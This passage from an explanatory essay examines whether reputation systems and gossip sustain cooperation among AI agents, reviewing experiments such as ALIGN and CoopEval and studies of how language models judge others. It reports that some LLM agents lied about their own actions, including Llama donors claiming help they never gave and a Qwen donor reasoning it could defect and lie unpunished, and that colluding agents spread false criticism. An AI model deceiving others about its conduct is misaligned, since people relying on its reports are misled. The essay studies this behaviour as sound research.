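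Grouping accounts by funder has the weaknesses already described, so a register could instead ask each agent for a credential linking it to a person or a registered company. This would also make reporters easier to hold to account. In Odouard and Price's model, a liar suffers because his next partner sees his bad label, but the partner can't see it if the liar reports under a new name every time.

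A responsible firm also helps Ann because she can complain to it or sue it when its agent cheats her. But a verified identity only shows her whom to blame. Ramji and colleagues point out that such credentials don't indicate the quality of a service. They also don't prevent a company from paying real people for false reviews, though that costs more than opening 80 accounts.

Xiong and colleagues didn't build or test this remedy, so there are no results to compare with those for Anduin and AgentValve. Whether anyone could enforce it depends on where the agents meet. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings: one organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may agree on common rules, or agents may meet in the open with no central authority. An organisation can identify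 its own agents, and members of a marketplace can require identification for entry. In the open, Ann can refuse to deal with anonymous agents, but she can't make them identify themselves.

The extra burden may be small for a company that is already registered. An individual developer, however, may have to pay for a check or reveal a home address, and someone without accepted documents may be unable to join. But an honest newcomer with a credential would not have to buy $50 of trust or wait for the right customer.

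People could lose more privacy than under Anduin, because a credential can connect all of a person's agents, purchases and reviews to a legal name. The irreplaceable pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick proposed would reduce this loss, since a register could show that each person has only one pseudonym without publishing who they are. But if Ann wants to sue Ben's owner, someone must be able to reveal the owner's name, and both she and the owner have to trust whoever holds it.

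## Whether reputation sustains cooperation among AI agents

An accurate register helps Ann only if others act on it. If Ben deals mostly with AI agents, they might ignore one another's records, help everybody or help nobody. In any of these cases, he would have no reason to protect his reputation.

### Early experiments

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had language-model agents play a donation game over successive generations. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that cooperation could emerge this way but depended on favourable starting conditions, and that the experiment covered few models. The agents also had central access to information about one another's dealings, and the game had a fixed end. Selfish agents who reasoned backwards from the last round would never have helped, so calculated self-interest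 doesn't explain the cooperation that emerged.

*Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* (Ren and colleagues, 2025) added gossip and partner choice. Its agents scored one another after meeting or hearing gossip, and used the scores to decide whom to stay connected to. But Zhu and colleagues point out that this system relied on placing some altruistic agents in the population. The study left open whether selfish agents would cooperate for the sake of their reputations.

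### Gossip among selfish strangers

Zhu and colleagues built a system called ALIGN to test whether reputation sustains cooperation among AI agents. In its donation game, agents alternate between the roles of donor and recipient. Helping takes 1 from the donor and gives the recipient 5. The same two agents never meet twice, so a recipient can't repay its donor directly.

Only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then writes a message to the whole group in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Every message stays in a permanent log, and a donor can read the log and its own memories of earlier rounds before deciding whether to help. In a comparison condition, recipients send no messages.

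The researchers also worked out when selfish agents could sustain cooperation. Let γ, the discount factor, be the value an agent puts on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. In a group where everyone helps, a donor loses c now, gains b in its next round as a recipient, loses c in the round after that, and so on. This is worth

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

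If nobody ever helps an agent again after it refuses once, refusing is worth 0. Helping is at least as good as refusing when γ ≥ c/b. With c = 1 and b = 3, γ must be at least one third. The same threshold applies to the chance of meeting again and to the chance of knowing a partner's reputation.

The strategy in the proof is to help anyone whom nobody has reported for refusing, and it has the same weakness as image scoring. A donor who refuses to help a known defector damages his own reputation, so he does better to help. The proof does not address this case. Recipients could solve this problem by reporting whether a refusal was justified, which is easier in ordinary language than with a single label such as "defected".

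The proof also relies on recipients to report truthfully, although they would lose nothing by lying, as in the model of Számadó and colleagues. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the theory allows for cooperation but doesn't predict it.

### Results with and without gossip

The table shows how often donors helped. Each group had nine agents, all running on the same model, and the researchers ran each condition five times. They told agents that the game would continue indefinitely, except in the fourth column, where agents knew which round would be last. The first four models are chat models, which answer directly. Zhu and colleagues class the other four as reasoning models, which are better at working through a problem before answering.

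| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end | Gossip, and donors also report on themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% | 0% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 22% |
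| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 0% |

Gossip increased cooperation in all eight models, though results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen varied widely from run to run. When agents knew when the game would end, most models cooperated little, which fits the theory, but GPT-4o mini and Llama still cooperated a good deal.

Gossip was less consistently useful in two other games. In a market with six sellers and six buyers, sellers could save money by supplying poor goods. Buyers' reviews raised the share of good products from 11% to 99% when the agents ran on DeepSeek with thinking on. With o4-mini, reviews raised the share only from 82% to 83%. In an investment game, Kimi agents invested nothing with or without gossip.

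### Reasoning models and chat models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025) suggested that stronger reasoning makes models less cooperative. Zhu and colleagues argue instead that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives, while chat models often cooperate when doing so doesn't benefit them.

The averages partly support them. In the indefinite game with gossip, where cooperation could be worthwhile, chat models cooperated 87% of the time and reasoning models 85%. When agents knew when the game would end, chat models cooperated 38% of the time and reasoning models under 1%. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.1, below this game's threshold of 0.2, chat models cooperated 50% of the time and reasoning models 14%.

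These averages compare models that differ in many ways besides reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 allows a more direct comparison because the researchers ran it with thinking on and off. It never cooperated in either mode without gossip or when the game had a known end. With a discount factor of 0.1, it cooperated 27% of the time with thinking off and never with thinking on. So reasoning may make a model more sensitive to incentives. But much of the apparent difference between chat and reasoning models comes from GPT-4o mini, which cooperated in every round even at a discount factor of 0.1.

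That kind of generosity benefits others, but it makes an agent easy to exploit. It is also poor evidence that reputation works. If Ben helps everyone regardless of what the log contains, a defector will still get Ben's help after others gossip about it.

### Defectors and liars

Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never helped or gossiped, to see whether the others would refuse to help it. The others helped it less as it met more of them, and mostly described it negatively. The researchers then tried two colluding agents that never helped anyone, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders.

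Neither test included an agent that earned a good record before defecting. An agent that never helps is the easiest to identify because all honest reports about it agree. An agent that built up trust over many rounds and then defected would be harder to identify because the log would still contain many honest reports praising it.

Ordinary agents sometimes spread false reports without being told to. One agent running on Gemini thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had just defected. Another, running on Qwen, condemned a donor that had helped it, and advised others not to help. The most cooperative groups evidently kept cooperating despite any errors in their reports, but the experiment doesn't show how many false reports would stop them.

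Donors had a clearer motive to lie when the researchers let them report on their own acts. Llama donors helped in only 15% of rounds and told the truth equally rarely. They apparently claimed to have helped nearly every time, so their claims were useless as evidence. One Qwen donor reasoned that nobody had a record yet, so it could refuse to help and lie about it without a credible threat of punishment.

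Recipients still reported what donors had done, so others could compare those reports with the donors' own. Cooperation stayed at 71% or more in five models but fell to 22% or less in the other three. The system was therefore robust to false self-reports only with some models, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as robust. Ann has a similar problem with reviews that sellers write about themselves, because adding an unreliable source can do harm even when a more reliable one is available.

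### What the agents were told

The prompts probably contributed to these results. They described each agent as selfish, far-sighted and rational, and contained no instruction to cooperate. But with gossip, donors received a reminder that the recipient would publish a message that everyone could see permanently, and recipients read that this message might affect how others treated the donor later. Without gossip, donors read that nobody else would observe the act. An agent could therefore get much of the argument for indirect reciprocity from its instructions.

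In the main experiments, agents also received advice on how to look for an equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues found that removing this advice had little effect on average cooperation, although cooperation rose from 60% to 91% for Gemini and fell from 94% to 58% for Llama and from 73% to 46% for Kimi. Some of these changes could be due to chance. When the researchers removed the agents' written reflections instead, Kimi and Qwen stopped cooperating altogether, while Gemini and Llama cooperated almost all the time.

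The groups were also very small. Nine agents form only 36 pairs, so the game stopped after 36 rounds, when every pair had been used, although the agents believed it would continue. By then, each agent had made only four decisions as a donor. An agent can read all 36 messages in a log, but it couldn't read every message in a market with thousands of sellers. The researchers suggest that an agent could look up only the messages about its current partner, as people do with online reviews.

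The wording of gossip seems to matter too. In one test, recipients could send only a 1 or a 0. When nobody had said what these meant, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20%. When everyone knew that 1 meant approval, it rose to 99%. Four other models still cooperated less with these agreed signals than with full messages, and Qwen fell from 69% to 36%. Language models may cooperate more with words because they have learned from human writing what praise and criticism usually lead to. If so, their cooperation depends partly on a norm they already share, rather than one they worked out from the game.

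### Reputation compared with repeated play

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, got much weaker results from reputation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Agents running on these models played one another in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own points.

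The researchers compared several arrangements meant to encourage cooperation. In repeated play, agents kept the same partners and remembered their past actions. In the reputation conditions, agents met new partners each round and saw what those partners had done in the last three rounds. One version showed only the partners' own games, while the other added second-order and higher-order information about how the partners' previous opponents had acted in earlier games, and so on. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

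The scores below run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates. They are averages over the models and games.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One meeting, no record | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 |
| New partners, first-order records | 0.32 |
| New partners, higher-order records | 0.23 |
| A mediator that agents can choose to act for them | 0.70 |
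| Contracts with payments that depend on what each side does | 0.80 |

Without a record, all the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Reputation increased cooperation, but much less than repeated play did. This is surprising because Tewolde and colleagues proved that every arrangement in the table except the first can sustain full cooperation among selfish players who expect to play for long enough. The proof for first-order records uses a weaker kind of equilibrium, which doesn't require players to have good reasons to carry out their threats.

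The agents did respond to bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. A partner would have little reason to earn a good record if agents treated it better without one. This comparison may be misleading, though, because partners lacked a history only in the first round. By later rounds, agents may have become warier of everyone because others had cheated them.

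Agents in the reputation conditions mentioned uncertainty about what others intended in 58% of their explanations. They did not explain their choices as reciprocity, though some agents in repeated play did. Repeated play may be easier because an agent only has to remember how one partner treated it. With new partners, it also has to expect that strangers will read its record and reward it.

In tests with the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when agents saw fewer past rounds and when another round was less likely. In theory, reputation should work better when another round is more likely, and cooperation in ALIGN generally rose as agents valued the future more.

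The researchers also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned most. The score for repeated play rose to 0.99, because models that succeeded in cooperating displaced the others. The researchers could not do the same calculation for reputation, so its score of 0.32 might rise or fall as users replaced unsuccessful agents.

### Whether more context helped

The average score fell from 0.32 to 0.23 with higher-order records, which should have helped agents tell justified defection from free-riding. The uncertainty ranges of the two averages overlap, so the decline could be due to chance. It occurred in all six models, but they played with one another, so their results were not independent.

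The finding is evidence against the idea that a fuller record will make AI agents cooperate. It is weaker evidence against judging acts in context, because Tewolde and colleagues did not give agents a norm for using the extra information. A fuller record shows who refused whom, but not which refusals should count against an agent. Suppose Ben has refused Carl, who had refused Dora. Under simple standing, Ann should still help Ben. But she may not know whether others follow that rule, and so whether they will excuse her for refusing someone like Carl.

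The extra history may also be hard to use. Agents did better with shorter histories too, which suggests that length was part of the problem. People may have the same difficulty, since students in the experiment by Tanaka and colleagues took longer to decide when they had to consider whom a recipient had refused. A register could spare its users this work by publishing a verdict under a stated norm, but someone would have to choose the norm.

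### How language models judge others

The norms models already use matter for that choice, because people may ask a model whether to trust someone. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* tested 21 models released before mid-2025 on 43,200 prompts. Each prompt described a donor helping or refusing to help a recipient, and gave the recipient's reputation. The model then had to judge the donor as good or bad.

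Nearly all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one, as the leading eight norms do. They disagreed more about bad recipients. Most approved of helping them but differed in how often they excused a refusal, which placed them between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule.

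Whether people will punish defectors depends partly on how often a model excuses justified refusals. Suppose everyone adopts the verdicts of a model that always approves of helping a bad recipient and excuses refusing one with probability a. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ben saves 1 by refusing a defector but loses a reputation worth 3 with probability 1 − a. Refusing is worthwhile only if 3(1 − a) < 1, so the model must excuse more than two thirds of justified refusals.

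The researchers simulated populations of 100 people who adopted various norms, with benefits five times the cost of helping. When everyone shared the same opinion of each person, cooperation reached about 96% under norms near stern judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. Most of the models' norms produced cooperation rates between 50% and 75%. GPT-4o's norm was near simple standing but produced less cooperation than that would suggest, because the model sometimes approved of people who had refused to help someone good.

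When people kept their opinions private, the ranking changed. Llama 3.3's norm produced almost no cooperation, and norms close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, produced a moderate amount. Hilbe and colleagues had also found that stern judging fails when people judge privately. The best model to consult would therefore depend on whether its users share their opinions.

These simulations assume that everyone consults the same model and accepts its judgment, which real users are unlikely to do. The models' judgments also varied with the situation and, to a lesser extent, with the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names. If Ann asked a model about two strangers with identical records, it might judge them differently for reasons unrelated to their behavior.

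### When several people have to cooperate

Many joint projects involve more than two people, so a person may have good and bad partners at the same time. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for norms that work in a three-player public goods game. Each player can contribute 1 to a pool, which grows by some factor before the players share it equally. If the factor is 2 and all three contribute, each gains 1. But a contributor gets back only two thirds of her own unit, so she would gain another third by keeping it.

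There are twelve situations to judge, since a player is good or bad, has zero, one or two good partners, and contributes or refuses. The most successful norms agree on five. Anyone with two good partners should contribute, and becomes bad by refusing. A good player with one good and one bad partner can refuse and stay good. The researchers summarise this as "all good, help; one bad, halt". The other seven verdicts can go either way, which gives 2⁷ = 128 norms.

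Suppose Carl has a bad reputation because of an accident, and Ann and Ben have good ones. Ann and Ben each have one bad partner, so they refuse to contribute. Carl has two good partners, so he should contribute. He puts in 1 and gets two thirds back, while Ann and Ben each receive two thirds without contributing. Carl loses a third but regains his good reputation, and all three can cooperate next time.

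If players stopped contributing only when they had two bad partners, they would hardly ever punish anyone, because defectors are rare in a cooperative population and usually appear one at a time. If 5% of players are bad, a player with two partners has exactly one bad partner 9.5% of the time and two only 0.25% of the time. To punish defectors more often, players have to stop contributing when just one partner is bad, even though that might seem harsh.

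Cooperation does not always require the rule, although Wei and colleagues call it necessary. With a factor of 2 and error rates of 2%, they found 656 stable combinations of norm and strategy that allowed some cooperation, and 528 of these did not follow the rule. The 128 that did were the most cooperative and the only ones still stable when the factor fell to 1.1.

Even under a good norm, a population can get stuck with almost everyone in bad standing. This happens under 12 of the 128 combinations if too few players have good reputations. A bad player then rarely meets two good partners, and these norms give him little or no other chance to recover. The problem appeared when observers wrongly condemned people much more often than they wrongly approved of them. A few undeserved good reputations can therefore help such a population recover, although they also protect some defectors.

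The researchers then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in this game, 50 times for each situation. The prompts used neutral labels instead of the words "cooperate" and "defect". Both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing, whatever the partners' reputations, which is close to image scoring. In other prompts, the researchers described the common features of the leading eight, or specified that the norm should resist free-riding and that refusing could be acceptable. The models then excused refusals more often, but mainly when both partners were bad. They excused a good player with one bad partner in only a minority of cases.

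Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are too forgiving to be reliable judges. Their conclusion follows if everyone agrees on each person's reputation, as their theory assumes. Simulations in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* suggest that the same forgiving norm would do relatively well if people judged each other privately. The models are also strict in one respect, since a judge that forgives Dora for helping a defector may still condemn Ben for refusing to help him.

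The two studies also show how much a judge's norm depends on its instructions. Telling models to maximise cooperation moved every model tested in the 2025 study towards image scoring. Telling GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that refusal was sometimes acceptable moved them away from it. Someone who wanted a model to follow standing would probably have to explain the rule rather than just state the goal.

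### Agents that learn from rewards

Language models learn about praise and punishment from human writing before they play any game. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) instead study reinforcement-learning agents, which have to learn from rewards alone. Earlier work usually made reputations visible to all such agents or kept each agent's opinions private, whereas Wu and Silva vary how widely opinions spread.

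Each agent rates every other agent on a scale from −1 to 1. When it sees another agent cooperate, it moves its opinion of that agent towards 1, and when it sees a defection, towards −1. Suppose the old opinion has a weight of 0.9 and the new act a weight of 0.1. If Ann's opinion of Ben is 0.5 and she sees him defect, her opinion falls to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35. Agents then gossip by averaging their opinions with those of agents within a certain distance. If Ann has two neighbours who saw nothing and still rate Ben at 0.5, all three end up at 0.45, so gossip lowers the neighbours' opinions of Ben but raises Ann's.

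One of the two games is a prisoner's dilemma in which the computer keeps regrouping the agents at random. In the other, Harvest, agents collect apples that grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and not at all when none are. Agents can also temporarily remove one another from the game. In earlier work, agents learned to preserve the apples mainly by shutting out competitors. Wu and Silva report that how far information spreads affects cooperation in both games, and that in Harvest spreading reputations led to higher rewards, less conflict and more sustainable harvesting.

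Agents that know nothing of human norms can apparently learn to respond to gossip, which is encouraging. But the system includes an agent's reputation in the reward the agent learns from. In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. If a good reputation added more than 1 to an agent's reward, the agent would do better by cooperating even if no other agent ever treated it better for doing so. In indirect reciprocity, by contrast, a good reputation is valuable only because others respond to it. A fixed rule also determines which acts count as cooperative, so the agents don't have to agree on a norm themselves.

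A fairer test of indirect reciprocity would remove reputation from the reward and let agents see only each other's reputations. If agents still cooperated, they must have learned to treat those with good reputations better. Geng and colleagues found something like this in simpler learning agents, but they gave the agents one of the "leading eight" norms and made reputations almost always visible.

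### Experiments that could explain the differences

It isn't clear why ALIGN produced so much more cooperation than CoopEval's reputation conditions. ALIGN's groups ran on one model, and ALIGN used written judgements and reminded agents that others would read them. Agents in CoopEval met other models and saw only records of past actions. The benefit of helping was also five times the cost in ALIGN, compared with twice the cost in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma.

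An experiment could test whether agents have trouble interpreting a history or lack a shared norm. Mixed groups would play the same game with records that give either a player's history or a verdict calculated under simple standing, each with or without an explanation of that norm. If verdicts raised cooperation without the explanation, agents had probably struggled to interpret the history. If adding the explanation to a history raised cooperation, they had probably lacked a shared norm. If neither helped, the agents might understand reputations but not expect others to act on them.

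Another experiment could separate the effect of the gossip's content from the effect of telling agents that gossip happens. The researchers would keep ALIGN's prompts and include some defectors, but in half of the groups they would secretly shuffle the names in the log so that messages contained no useful information about a particular partner. If donors in those groups helped just as often, the reminder that others were watching would explain ALIGN's results better than the content of the gossip. If donors helped good partners less and defectors more, the agents must have been using the information in the messages.

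Both experiments should use larger groups and end the game at random, so that agents who expect an uncertain future are right. Some defectors should also help until others trust them, because an agent that can identify only those who never help would not protect Ann from a seller like Ben.
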